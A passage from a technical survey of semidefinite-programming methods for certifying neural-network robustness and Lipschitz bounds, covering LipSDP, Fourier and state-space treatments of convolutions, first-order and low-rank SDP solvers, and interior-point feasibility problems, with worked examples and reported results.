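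The theorem can apply to a signal network with one channel, kernel length 3 and stride 2. Neighbouring windows share exactly one input, so the proportionality condition always holds. If every third unit is decided, the undecided units form separate pairs, and the theorem applies if its other conditions hold. If all units are undecided, they form a chain in which each interior unit shares an input with each of its two neighbours. Azuma and colleagues leave open this case, pairs whose shared weights are not proportional, and graphs that contain cycles.

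## Using the repetition of weights across positions

Splitting the SDP by its zeros would work equally well if every position in the image had its own kernel. Sharing one kernel can reduce the computation further, because a certificate for one position can serve for all of them if the whole problem is the same at every position. Apart from its borders, a purely convolutional network meets this condition when the problem is to determine how sensitive the network is over all inputs, and researchers have used the repetition mainly for this problem. Robustness around a particular image doesn't meet the condition because the image varies from position to position.

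### The Lipschitz constant and LipSDP

The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

with both lengths in the ℓ2 norm. The simplest upper bound is the norm product, which multiplies the largest singular values of all the weight matrices. It is usually loose, because the signal that one layer amplifies most is rarely the signal that the next layer amplifies most.

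Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a tighter bound, LipSDP. It uses the same kind of multipliers as DeepSDP, but applies them to the difference between two runs of the network. Let Δx, Δs and Δz be the differences in the input, the weighted sums and the ReLU outputs. The biases cancel. Since the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, every unit satisfies

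Δz(Δs − Δz) ≥ 0.

For a network f(x) = V·ReLU(Wx + b), LipSDP gives each unit a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, collects them in a diagonal matrix T, and minimises ρ subject to the condition that

| | Δx | Δz |
|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | −ρI | WᵀT |
| **Δz** | TW | VᵀV − 2T |

has no positive eigenvalue. The quadratic form of this matrix is ‖VΔz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² plus twice the weighted sum of the unit constraints. The form is never positive and the weighted sum is never negative, so ‖VΔz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on L.

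The original version also had multipliers for pairs of units, which was a mistake. The pairwise inequality is valid within a single run, as in DeepSDP, but not for differences between two runs. Suppose that the weighted sum of one unit rises from 0 to 1 while that of another rises from −1 to 0. The two values of Δs differ by 0 and the two values of Δz differ by 1, so the pairwise constraint would require 1 · (0 − 1) ≥ 0, which is false. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a diagonal T for this reason, while the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still refers readers to the 2019 set of multipliers.

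Two of the 2019 variants remain valid. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per unit, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 units and 735 seconds for 3,000, so its running time grew nearly as the cube of the width. On five-layer MNIST networks, its bounds were tighter than those of the two earlier methods that Fazlyab and colleagues could run at that depth. They suggested unrolling convolutional networks and left the use of the convolutional structure to future work.

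Unrolling the example network in this way gives a matrix with 5,588 rows and 4,804 multipliers. The matrix has no row for the constant because constants cancel in differences.

### One small matrix per frequency

Suppose that a convolution has stride 1 and that the signal wraps around at its ends. Its unrolled matrix is then circulant. Apply it to a wave, whose value at position j is e^(iθj), where θ is a frequency that fits a whole number of cycles into the signal. Shifting a wave only multiplies it by a number, and a convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies. The output is therefore a wave of the same frequency, multiplied by

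K̂(θ) = Σ_q K_q e^(iθq).

With several channels, K_q and K̂(θ) are matrices with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The discrete Fourier transform writes a signal of n positions as a sum of n waves. Since a convolution doesn't mix frequencies, the transform turns the unrolled matrix into n separate matrices of the same shape as K_q, one per frequency.

Here is a network on four numbers with one channel, where the indices wrap around:

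sⱼ = xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁, zⱼ = ReLU(sⱼ), yⱼ = zⱼ − zⱼ₊₁.

The LipSDP matrix has eight rows. If all four multipliers equal t, the Fourier transform splits it into four 2 × 2 matrices. Let w and v be the factors by which the two convolutions multiply a wave. The matrix for that wave has no positive eigenvalue exactly when

2t ≥ |v|² and ρ(2t − |v|²) ≥ t²|w|².

| Wave | \|w\|² | \|v\|² | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
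| Constant: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | ρ ≥ 2t |
| Period four (two waves) | 2 | 2 | ρ ≥ t²/(t − 1), with t > 1 |
| Alternating: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 4 | t ≥ 2 |

The smallest feasible ρ is 4, at t = 2, so L is at most 2. This bound is exact because, when all four units are active, yⱼ = xⱼ − xⱼ₊₂, so changing the input by (1, 0, −1, 0) changes the output by (2, 0, −2, 0), which is twice as long.

The product of the two convolutions' norms is 4, because each can double the norm of a signal. But they cannot both double the same signal, because the first doubles only constant signals and removes alternating ones, while the second does the opposite.

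An image needs a pair of frequencies, one for each direction. If a network of wrap-around layers has N positions and C channels, including the input channels, one matrix with NC rows becomes N matrices with C rows each. This reduces the sum of the cubes of the row counts by a factor of N². The column sweep reduced that sum about tenfold on the example network.

### Stride and zero padding

When a convolution layer has stride 2, shifting its input shifts its output only if the shift is an even number of pixels. The example network has two such layers in sequence, so the shift must be a multiple of four pixels for both outputs to shift. We can therefore treat each 4 × 4 block of pixels as a single position with 16 channels. The first layer then has 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 channels per position, and the second has 32.

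If these two layers wrapped around, the 5,488-row part of the LipSDP matrix for the input and the convolution layers would split into 49 matrices of 112 rows each. The cubes of their row counts would add up to 0.04% of the cube of 5,488. Stride makes the blocks larger, but the reduction is still very large.

Zero padding breaks the circulant pattern, so the Fourier split is no longer exact, but it can still give a safe bound. The zero-padded network is equivalent to a network on a larger, wrap-around canvas that sets every output outside the image to zero after each layer. The canvas surrounds the image with a border of zeros wide enough that no window reaches from one edge of the image around to the opposite edge. A unit whose output is always zero still satisfies Δz(Δs − Δz) ≥ 0, because Δz = 0. Any LipSDP certificate for the wrap-around canvas without the zeroing step therefore also holds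 for the zero-padded network, although the bound may be looser.

### Why one multiplier per channel is enough

The Fourier split needs equal multipliers within a channel, since multipliers that vary with position would mix the frequencies. A symmetry argument shows that for stride 1 and wrap-around padding, this restriction loses nothing. It has four premises:

1. Shifts leave the set of inputs unchanged. LipSDP considers all pairs of inputs, and shifting both inputs preserves their distance.
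2. Shifts leave the constraints unchanged. Shifting the input of a layer shifts its output, and every position has the same activation function.
3. Shifts leave the objective unchanged. LipSDP bounds the length of the change in the output, which is the same after a shift.
4. The problem is convex, so the average of several feasible solutions is feasible.

If every multiplier in any optimal set is shifted by one position, the first three premises imply that the new set is feasible with the same ρ. The same holds for every other shift. By the fourth premise, the average of all these sets is also feasible with the same ρ. Each multiplier in the average is the mean of the original multipliers in its channel, so all positions in a channel share one value.

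The same argument applies to a primal SDP, where averaging gives a lifted matrix whose entry for two units depends only on their channels and relative positions.

Stride weakens the conclusion because it leaves fewer shifts. In the wrap-around version of the example network's convolution layers, the argument leaves 64 distinct multipliers in the first layer and 32 in the second, compared with 4,704 in total without symmetry. Using one multiplier per channel, 48 in total, would still give a valid bound, but it could be looser. The argument does not justify LipSDP-Layer, which also makes different channels share a multiplier.

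### Why the argument fails around a particular image

Local robustness violates each of the first three premises.

The perturbation set is a box or ball around the image x̂, and a shift moves its centre. Measuring the input from x̂ makes an ℓ2 ball symmetric under shifts, but each unit's bias then includes its response to x̂, so the asymmetry reappears in the constraints.

The bounds on the weighted sums also differ by position, for example between units over a pen stroke and units over the blank background of an MNIST image. Some units are provably active, some provably inactive and some undecided, and a tight certificate requires treating them differently.

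The final layers also break the symmetry. In the example network, Linear(1568,100) has a separate weight for each of the 49 positions in every channel, so the margin depends on where a feature occurs. The same problem affects the global Lipschitz bound, even though the first premise holds in that case.

A verifier can still share multipliers across positions in an image and get a valid bound, but without the symmetry the bound may be looser. Sharing the intervals can also loosen the bound. For example, if one unit has s between 1 and 2 and a unit at another position has s between −2 and −1, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2. If both units use the upper line of the triangle for the common interval [−2, 2], which is z ≤ (s + 2)/2, the bound rises to 2.5.

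### A convolution as a system with memory

Control theory can use the repetition without unrolling or wrapping the signal around. It treats the convolution as a system that reads the signal one position at a time and stores the last few values as its state. For a kernel of length 3, the state holds the two previous inputs. At each step the system reads a new input, computes the weighted sum of all three values and drops the oldest.

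Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, turn this description into a layer-by-layer certificate. Let Δx now be the difference between the states of two runs. The certificate assigns it a storage value ΔxᵀPΔx, where P has no negative eigenvalue. For a layer with input difference Δu and output difference Δz, one matrix inequality guarantees that at every step

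increase in storage ≤ ΔuᵀG₀Δu − ΔzᵀG₁Δz.

The next step is to sum this inequality over the whole signal. The storage starts at zero, because zero padding makes both initial states zero, and it cannot end below zero. The total of ΔzᵀG₁Δz is therefore at most the total of ΔuᵀG₀Δu. The next layer uses G₁ as its input matrix, and so on through the network. If the first matrix in the chain is γ²I and the last is I, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ.

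For a layer with kernel length k, the matrix inequality has k·c_in + c_out rows, where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels. The number of rows does not depend on the signal length, and the bound is valid for signals of every length. One test network had three convolution layers with kernel length 3, which increased the number of channels from 1 to 3, then 5, then 10. The matrix inequalities for these layers have 6, 14 and 25 rows.

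On this network, with random kernels, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer gave better bounds for short signals, but their running time rose steeply with signal length. Pauli and colleagues report that their method outperformed LipSDP-Layer for signals longer than 15. They also tested their method on six networks with pooling and fully connected layers, where its bounds were close to those of LipSDP and clearly better than the norm product.

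The method represents pooling only by its Lipschitz constant. In one dimension, average pooling over ℓ values shrinks differences by at least a factor of √ℓ, and max pooling never enlarges them if its windows do not overlap. Using only this constant avoids the stepwise maxima that the local SDP requires, but discards information about which value in the window was largest. When max pooling follows a convolution layer, the matrix G must also be diagonal, so the certificate can no longer account for combinations of channels.

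### What the layer-by-layer certificate loses

The inequality for a layer uses the same matrix G at every position, which reduces accuracy compared with LipSDP. Pauli and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it can be large when there are few channels.

The four-number example shows the problem. It has only one channel between its two convolutions, so G₁ is a single number g. The second convolution doubles alternating signals, which requires g ≥ 4. The first convolution doubles constant signals, which requires γ² ≥ 4g. The best bound is therefore γ = 4, the same as the norm product, although the true constant is 2. The same kernels give the same bound on long zero-padded signals. With several channels, G can at least distinguish the combinations that the next layer amplifies from those it suppresses.

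Treating the two convolutions as a single system with a joint state avoids this loss. By the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma from control theory, a suitable storage matrix then exists if the LipSDP condition holds at every frequency. This recovers the bound of 2, but the matrix inequality is larger because it contains both layers.

### Two-dimensional systems

An image has no single reading order, so the system needs one state that moves horizontally and another that moves vertically. Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023) describe convolution layers in this form in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*. They treat the whole network as one two-dimensional linear system connected to its activation functions, and use robust control theory to estimate the Lipschitz constant.

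The number of states matters because each one adds a row to the matrix inequality. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers*, give a form with c_in·r₁ + c_out·r₂ states, where r₁ and r₂ depend on the kernel's size in the two directions. This is enough because the convolution can be computed in two stages, without storing a whole patch. The horizontal state stores r₁ earlier inputs for each input channel, and the system uses these to compute the contribution of each kernel row. The vertical state stores r₂ partial sums for each output channel until the remaining rows have arrived. When the numbers of input and output channels are equal, no representation of this type has fewer states.

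The same paper also covers strided convolutions. For a rough count on the example network, regroup each 2 × 2 block of inputs as one position with four times as many channels. The 4 × 4 kernels with stride 2 then become 2 × 2 kernels with stride 1, so r₁ = r₂ = 1. With one row for each state, input channel and output channel, the matrix inequalities compare with those of a layer-by-layer LipSDP as follows:

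| Layer | Rows after unrolling | Rows as a 2-D system |
|---|---|---|
| Conv(1,16,4,2,1) | 3,920 | 40 |
| Conv(16,32,4,2,1) | 4,704 | 192 |
| Linear(1568,100) | 1,668 | 1,668 |
| Linear(100,10) | 110 | 110 |

The convolution layers now add almost nothing to the count, and the first linear layer has by far the largest matrix. The cube of its size is 2.7% of the cube of 5,588, which is similar to the finest split by zeros, but the layers need to share far less data. The second convolution layer and the linear layer share a single 32 × 32 matrix in the certificate instead of 1.2 million separate entries.

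This approach again loses accuracy. The linear layer weights each position differently, but the certificate must use the same 32 × 32 matrix for all 49 positions. In two dimensions, the usual storage functions also give only a sufficient condition, so a bound that holds at every pair of frequencies may have no certificate of this form.

### Measured bounds and running times

Pauli, Allgöwer and Gramlich (2024) extended the approach to general architectures in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*. Their method combines two-dimensional systems for the convolution layers with ordinary matrix inequalities for the linear layers. They report that it gives bounds that are significantly lower than the norm product but takes more computation.

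Other successors of LipSDP try to handle deeper networks or improve the solver. LipSDP's running time and memory use grow quickly with the number of layers. ECLipsE processes layers one at a time and stores a constant number of matrices per layer, so its memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). This helps with deep networks but leaves each unrolled convolution layer as wide as before. According to *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024), the older technique of cutting a network into shallower pieces and multiplying their Lipschitz constants has the same limitation.

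*On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) recasts the SDP as an eigenvalue problem suited to first-order methods and applies it to networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The published code includes a run on an MNIST network with 203,530 parameters, which matches a single hidden layer of 256 units. A standard SDP solver gave a bound of 4.82 in 47 seconds, and the first-order method gave 4.98 in 10 seconds. This run does not test the use of repeated weights, because the network has no convolution layers.

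### What a global bound says about one image

A Lipschitz bound can prove robustness without any further optimisation. Let m be the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score at x̂. If the input moves by at most r, the vector of scores moves by at most L·r, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L·r. As Fazlyab and colleagues prove, the class therefore cannot change as long as

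√2·L·r < m.

With a bound of L = 5, for example, the test proves robustness at r = 0.3 only if the score gap is above 2.12. A tighter SDP can lower this threshold only as far as the true Lipschitz constant allows. If that constant is 3, the threshold at r = 0.3 cannot fall below 1.27. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of each score difference directly can do somewhat better, because it avoids the factor √2.

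The main advantage is that one SDP covers every image. The standard solver took 47 seconds on the fully connected network above, which is less than 5 milliseconds per image when spread over the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. A local SDP must be solved again for each image, and usually for each wrong class.

The test is much weaker for ℓ∞ perturbations. A change of up to 0.1 in each of 784 pixels can have an ℓ2 length of 2.8, so with a Lipschitz bound of 5, the test requires a score gap of 19.8.

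A global bound also includes sensitivity that is irrelevant to the image being verified. Suppose the correct class always has score 1 and the other class has score 10·ReLU(x − 5). Starting from x = 0, the predicted class does not change until x reaches 5.1. But the score difference has a Lipschitz constant of 10 because it is steep beyond x = 5, so the global test proves robustness only up to a distance of 0.1. This is one reason such tests work best on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

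Using the known range of each unit makes LipSDP local and its bound tighter. A unit that is inactive on the whole ball has slope 0, and a unit that is active throughout has slope 1. In the example above, the ReLU is inactive up to x = 5, so a local bound would be 0 for any radius up to 5. In a convolution layer, however, the slopes then differ between positions, which removes the symmetry that allowed a single multiplier per channel.

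## Solving the relaxation without storing the matrix

Around a particular image, each position needs its own multipliers, so a verifier cannot shrink the SDP by sharing them, but it can still use the shared kernel for the arithmetic. Dathathri and colleagues keep the full SDP, with separate multipliers for every unit, and replace operations on the large matrix with passes through the network. Low-rank factorisation instead stores only a few numbers per unit. Both methods save a lot of memory but need an extra step to turn an approximate solution into a proof.

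### A bound from any multipliers

As in the dual form of the SDP, the method adds the constraints to the margin, weighted by nonnegative multipliers. This sum, the Lagrangian, is at least as large as the margin on every real run and has the form

c + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx = c + ½vᵀMv,

where x contains all units, v = (1, x), and the matrix M has g in its first row and column and H in the rest.

A standard solver imposes an eigenvalue condition on this matrix. Dathathri and colleagues turn any violation of the condition into a penalty. They first rescale every unit so that its known interval becomes [−1, 1], which means that no entry of v has a square above 1. They then give each entry another multiplier κⱼ ≥ 0 and compute the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M. If it is negative, call it −δ; otherwise set δ = 0. For every real run, vᵀMv is then at most Σ(κⱼ + δ)vⱼ², and therefore

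margin ≤ c + ½ Σⱼ (κⱼ + δ).

This bound holds for all nonnegative multipliers, so the solver can minimise the right-hand side with gradient steps and return the lowest value it finds.

For the network with two inputs and two ReLUs at ε = 1, the multipliers 0.707, 0.854 and 0.354 proved the SDP bound of 2.414. Suppose that a solver stops at 0.70, 0.85 and 0.35 and returns a bound of 2.4, which is too low to prove with these constraints. The smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix is then −0.0029. Without rescaling, the squares are at most 1 for the constant and each input, and at most 4 for each unit, which add up to 11. Adding the penalty of 11 × 0.0029 to 2.4 gives a proven bound of 2.432.

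The penalty grows with network size because δ is counted once for every unit. For the example network, δ = 0.001 raises the bound by about 2.8. The multipliers κ help by absorbing negative eigenvalues early in the optimisation, although there is always an optimal solution in which they are zero for all units.

The solver starts with all constraint multipliers at zero and κ at its best value for that choice, which a formula gives directly. For a linear margin, this starting bound equals the bound from the last hidden layer's intervals alone, so every later improvement comes from the SDP's constraints.

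### One product with the matrix

To find the smallest eigenvalue, the solver uses the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. Take one convolution layer with inputs x, outputs z and unrolled matrix W. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for its ReLU equations and D that of the multipliers for its input bounds. Leaving aside the constant and the rescaling, the quadratic part of the certificate is

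xᵀDx + zᵀΛz − zᵀΛWx.

Its matrix turns a vector with input part p and output part q into

Dp − ½WᵀΛq  and  Λq − ½ΛWp.

Computing Wp means applying the convolution to p without its bias. Multiplying by Wᵀ sends each output's value back to the inputs in its window, the same operation that training uses to propagate gradients.

In this example, the six-number signal is convolved with the kernel (1, −1, 2), with stride 1 and no padding. Every ReLU multiplier is 2 and every input multiplier is 1, with p = (1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0) and q = (1, 1, 0, 0).

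1. Sliding the kernel along p gives Wp = (−1, 4, −1, 1).
2. The output part is 2q − Wp = (3, −2, 1, −1).
3. Sending q back places one copy of the kernel at the first position and one at the second. Their sum is Wᵀq = (1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0).
4. The input part is p − Wᵀq = (0, 2, −1, −1, 0, 0).

The computation stores only the layer's three kernel weights and never forms W. The multipliers can differ from position to position because the computation applies them elementwise, before or after the convolution.

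In the example network, one run through the hidden layers takes 549,568 multiplications, so a product with the certificate matrix takes about 1.1 million. A fully connected network with the same layer sizes would need about 15 million, and a product with a dense matrix of 5,589 rows would need about 31 million. The zeros in the certificate matrix account for this reduction, while its repeated entries save memory.

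Dathathri and colleagues write the Lagrangian as ordinary network code and use automatic differentiation to compute g and the products with H. One product with H takes roughly twice as long as a forward and backward pass. Automatic differentiation also gives the gradient of the bound with respect to the multipliers if one treats the eigenvector as fixed.

### From an estimated eigenvector to a proof

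The Lanczos algorithm estimates the smallest eigenvalue from the span of a limited number of matrix-vector products, so apart from rounding error, its estimate is never too low. It can be too high, however, which can make δ too small and the bound invalid. For their reported bounds, Dathathri and colleagues compute all the eigenvalues with a standard dense routine.

On the convolutional networks, estimating the eigenvalue with 200 Lanczos iterations took about 0.1 seconds, while computing it exactly took 5 minutes. On a larger problem, the times were 0.2 seconds and 2 hours. For one CIFAR-10 network, switching from the estimated to the exact eigenvalue changed the bound by 0.14 on average, while the mean gap between the verified bound and the attack was 0.60.

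The method thus forms the matrix only for the final check. This is easy for the example network, whose matrix takes up 250 megabytes, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that even one exact decomposition may be infeasible for larger models. They suggest using high-confidence error bounds for the Lanczos estimate instead. Another option is to choose δ slightly larger than the estimate and attempt a sparse Cholesky factorisation of the shifted matrix. Up to rounding, this succeeds only if all eigenvalues of the shifted matrix are positive. Eliminating the units column by column, as in the sweep across the image, would let the factorisation use the zeros of the convolution layers.

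### Results on convolutional networks

The main experiments used two convolutional architectures. CNN-A has convolution layers with 16 and 32 output channels and a linear layer of 100 units, while CNN-B has convolution layers with 32 and 128 output channels and a linear layer of 250 units. The paper reports roughly 10,000 activations for CNN-A and roughly 20,000 for CNN-B.

CNN-A is probably the architecture of the example network. The paper lists a stride of 1 for CNN-A's second convolution, while the example network uses 2, but the paper's count of about 200,000 parameters is closer to what a stride of 2 would give. With that stride and a padding of 1, the CIFAR-10 version has about 215,000 weights and 9,300 activations. With a stride of 1, it would have more than 700,000 weights.

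The table gives verified accuracies for the convolutional classifiers at the main perturbation sizes, on 500 test images each. "Mixed" training averages the loss on clean and attacked images, and "wide" means the training perturbations were about twice as large as those in the test.

| Network and training | Data, ε | PGD ceiling | SDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A, PGD | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
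| CNN-A, mixed | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CNN-A, mixed, wide | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CNN-B, PGD | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CNN-B, PGD, wide | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

The first two rows are the paper's main results, which its abstract rounds to a rise from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. These results showed in 2020 that the SDP relaxation remains useful on convolutional networks that weren't trained to be easy to verify. The bounds are looser for larger perturbations. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the SDP verified 43.4% of 100 images, while PGD gave an upper bound of 80%.

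The solver took up to 60,000 steps on the MNIST convolutional networks and 150,000 on the CIFAR-10 ones. The longest runs took about three hours on one P100 graphics card, compared with 15 minutes for fully connected networks.

The SDP was also applied to a convolutional decoder, which produces an MNIST image from a short code. The goal was to prove that the image's squared error stays below a threshold when the code changes slightly. This error is quadratic in the outputs, so the SDP can use it directly. The SDP verified half of the test cases at a perturbation size of about 0.5, while interval arithmetic verified half only up to about 0.01.

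For small fully connected networks, an interior-point solver can show how much of the remaining gap comes from stopping the first-order solver early. On ten such problems, the SDP optimum exceeded the attack's margin by 0.80 on average, and the first-order solver added only 0.10 to that gap. Better intervals for the hidden units helped more. On the network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, replacing interval arithmetic with bound propagation raised verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%, compared with an upper bound of 93.4% from PGD. This supports the earlier guess that better intervals explain part of LayerSDP's gain on the same network.

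No interior-point result exists for the convolutional networks, so the cause of their larger gaps is less certain. CNN-B has a wider gap than CNN-A, and preliminary tests on larger networks showed still looser bounds. The relaxation or incomplete optimisation could be responsible, and Dathathri and colleagues call for improving either the relaxation or the optimisation.

### Low-rank factorisation

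In the geometric reading of the SDP, every variable is a vector, and the lifted matrix P is the table of their dot products. These vectors may need as many dimensions as P has rows, but a few are often enough. Burer–Monteiro factorisation fixes a small dimension r, writes P = UUᵀ, where each row of U holds the r entries of one variable's vector, and optimises over U. For the example network with r = 10, U has 55,890 entries, compared with 15.6 million distinct entries in P.

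*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) applied this factorisation to verification. The factorised problem is the original exact problem when r = 1 and the full SDP when r equals the number of rows. Values in between give relaxations at least as tight as the SDP. In the two-unit network, r = 2 already reproduces the SDP bound because all vectors in the SDP's optimal solution lie in one plane.

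The factorised problem is not convex. In the same network, the optimal vector **x₂** can point in either direction along a line perpendicular to **e**, and both choices give the same lifted matrix up to the order of the units. If the order of the units is fixed, reversing every component perpendicular to **e** gives exactly the same P. But averaging the two solutions gives both units a weighted sum of ε and an output of 1.207ε, which violates the ReLU equation.

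A local solver can therefore stop at a point that isn't the global optimum, and its value may lie below the true maximum of the margin, so it isn't a safe upper bound. Chiu and Zhang insert the multipliers that the solver returns with its solution into the dual of the full SDP and correct for any negative eigenvalue as above. If the corrected bound equals the value of the factorised problem, the solution is globally optimal.

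They also prove that this test is conclusive under a condition called LICQ, which requires the gradients of all active constraints to be linearly independent. The multipliers at a local optimum are then unique. If the certificate matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the corresponding eigenvector gives a direction that improves the solution once U has an extra column. For ReLU networks, LICQ holds if no unit is at the corner of its activation function.

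The main experiment used ℓ2 perturbations and a network for which PGD gave an upper bound of 77.4% on the share of images that could be verified. The low-rank method verified 76.2% of images, compared with 20.9% for linear relaxations and 67.2% for α,β-CROWN within its time limit. The low-rank method needed a rank of at most 10 and took a comparable amount of time to the best linear relaxation. The networks came from an earlier study of linear relaxations, and the ones Dathathri and colleagues reused from that study were fully connected.

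Convolution also makes the derivatives of the ReLU equations sparser. At r = 10, they have about 5.5 million nonzeros for the example network, compared with about 75 million for a fully connected network with the same layer sizes. A general-purpose solver that accepts sparse derivatives could use this sparsity directly, although factorising the resulting linear systems would add nonzeros.

### Doubly non-negative relaxations

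Low-rank factorisation can also make a tighter relaxation more practical. For every ReLU with input s and output z, both z and z − s are nonnegative, so all products of these quantities are also nonnegative when the network runs on an actual input. A doubly non-negative relaxation uses these quantities as its variables and requires the lifted matrix to have no negative eigenvalues or entries.

In the two-unit network at ε = 1, this excludes the SDP's optimal matrix, in which the product (z₁ − s₁)(z₂ − s₂) is −0.207, a value no real run can produce. Brown and colleagues had shown in 2022 that verification becomes exact if P must have the form BBᵀ with a nonnegative matrix B. Enforcing that condition is NP-hard, and the doubly non-negative condition is its simplest tractable relaxation.

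In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) solve the doubly non-negative relaxation with a rank-two factorisation. Many entries of P are zero at the solution, so many constraints are active and the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) fails. The multipliers are therefore not unique, and the ones the solver returns may not prove optimality even when others would. So Zhang and colleagues search all multipliers consistent with the solution for those that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix. If this eigenvalue is nonnegative, the solution is globally optimal.

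The experiments used fully connected networks with random weights and two inputs. On 100 networks with one hidden layer of 10 units, the method reached the exact answer in 95% of cases. When width and depth varied, it reached the global optimum of the relaxation in 84–100% of cases, depending on the architecture. The relaxation was exact in all but two cases. The test never certified a suboptimal solution, but in 0.075% of cases it failed to certify an exact bound because the search ran out of time.

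The largest running-time tests used toy networks with k hidden layers of k units, all weights equal to 1 and a single input point. An interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11, while the time for the factorised problem grew much more slowly. This comparison excludes the time to find a certificate, which requires solving an SDP as large as the doubly non-negative relaxation. Zhang and colleagues solved that SDP with an interior-point method and left a scalable version to future work.

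The relaxation has not been tested on convolution, and it would lose much of the sparsity of a convolution layer because it constrains the product of every pair of variables, including units at opposite sides of the image. For the example network, two variables per input and hidden unit give a matrix with 11,177 rows and about 62 million distinct entries, even before adding variables for the input bounds. If most of these entries have nonzero multipliers, a product with the certificate matrix can no longer be computed in a few passes through the network. Constraining only pairs that share a window or a strip would preserve the sparsity but make the relaxation somewhat looser.

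### One SDP for all classes

The methods so far solve a separate problem for each wrong class, which means 99 for an image from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine these problems into one. They add a variable βⱼ for each wrong class, equal to 1 for the class with the largest margin and 0 for the others. The combined margin is then

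Σⱼ βⱼf(x)ⱼ − f(x)ᵢ,  with Σⱼ βⱼ = 1.

The products βⱼf(x)ⱼ are quadratic, so the SDP can represent them with one added row per wrong class. In the relaxation, β can be a mixture of classes, so Boyer and colleagues add inequalities that limit the products of β with the scores.

They also remove provably active units by replacing them with their weighted sums. This creates products between distant layers, which the chordal decomposition does not contain, so they use linear bounds instead. The smaller problem is faster to solve but can give a looser bound.

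All three tested networks were fully connected. The results below show how many correctly classified images each method verified and its average time per image. The comparison method is LayerSDP, which solves one SDP per class.

| Network | ε | One SDP for all classes | LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 100, MNIST | 0.026 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| 9 × 200, MNIST | 0.015 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
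| CIFAR-100 network | 0.001 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image |

With ten classes, the combined SDP was slower than LayerSDP on both networks and verified fewer images on one of them. The gain on the 9 × 200 network may come from constraints that LayerSDP did not include, which are made by multiplying pairs of linear inequalities. With 100 classes, the combined method was about 34 times as fast as LayerSDP on the one image available for comparison. The 139 images are the ones out of 1,000 that the network classified correctly, so its verified accuracy is 12.1%.

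In another test, on a merged collection of image datasets, the running time stayed stable as the number of classes rose to 67. Boyer and colleagues use the interior-point solver MOSEK and store the matrices. Their objective would also work with the solver of Dathathri and colleagues, which accepts quadratic properties. That solver can take hours on a convolutional network, so combining the classes could save a lot of time, but neither paper tests this.

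### Interior-point vanishing

An SDP is strictly feasible if some allowed matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Interior-point methods approach the optimum from inside the feasible set, so they rely on such matrices. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that SDPs for deep networks are often not strictly feasible.

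Strict feasibility fails, for example, when a unit's upper bound is 0. The interval constraint then forces the unit's squared value, which is on the diagonal of P, to be 0. A matrix with a zero on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues must have a zero eigenvalue, so P cannot be positive definite. Verifiers normally remove such units first. Ueda and colleagues argue that bound propagation misses some inactive units, but their proof covers only units whose stated upper bound is 0.

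They also prove that the smallest eigenvalue of any allowed P is at most P's smallest diagonal entry, which is small if some unit has small incoming weights and a small bias. A single unit can therefore nearly eliminate the interior, but this limit does not necessarily tighten with depth.

The main evidence for the effect of depth is experimental. Ueda and colleagues trained networks with 20 units per layer on MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, then computed in high-precision arithmetic the largest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix. This value averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ for two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for eight. From ten layers on, the solver usually failed, and the values it did return were zero up to numerical error. A strictly feasible matrix may still exist at that depth, but an ordinary solver could make little use of it.

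They tried five remedies on 28 × 28 MNIST images, again with 20 units per layer. The table shows how often the solver succeeded with the two most effective ones and with two existing relaxations, over 50 problems at each depth:

| Layers | 2018 SDP | LayerSDP | ReLU equations with tolerance 0.01 | No intervals on hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
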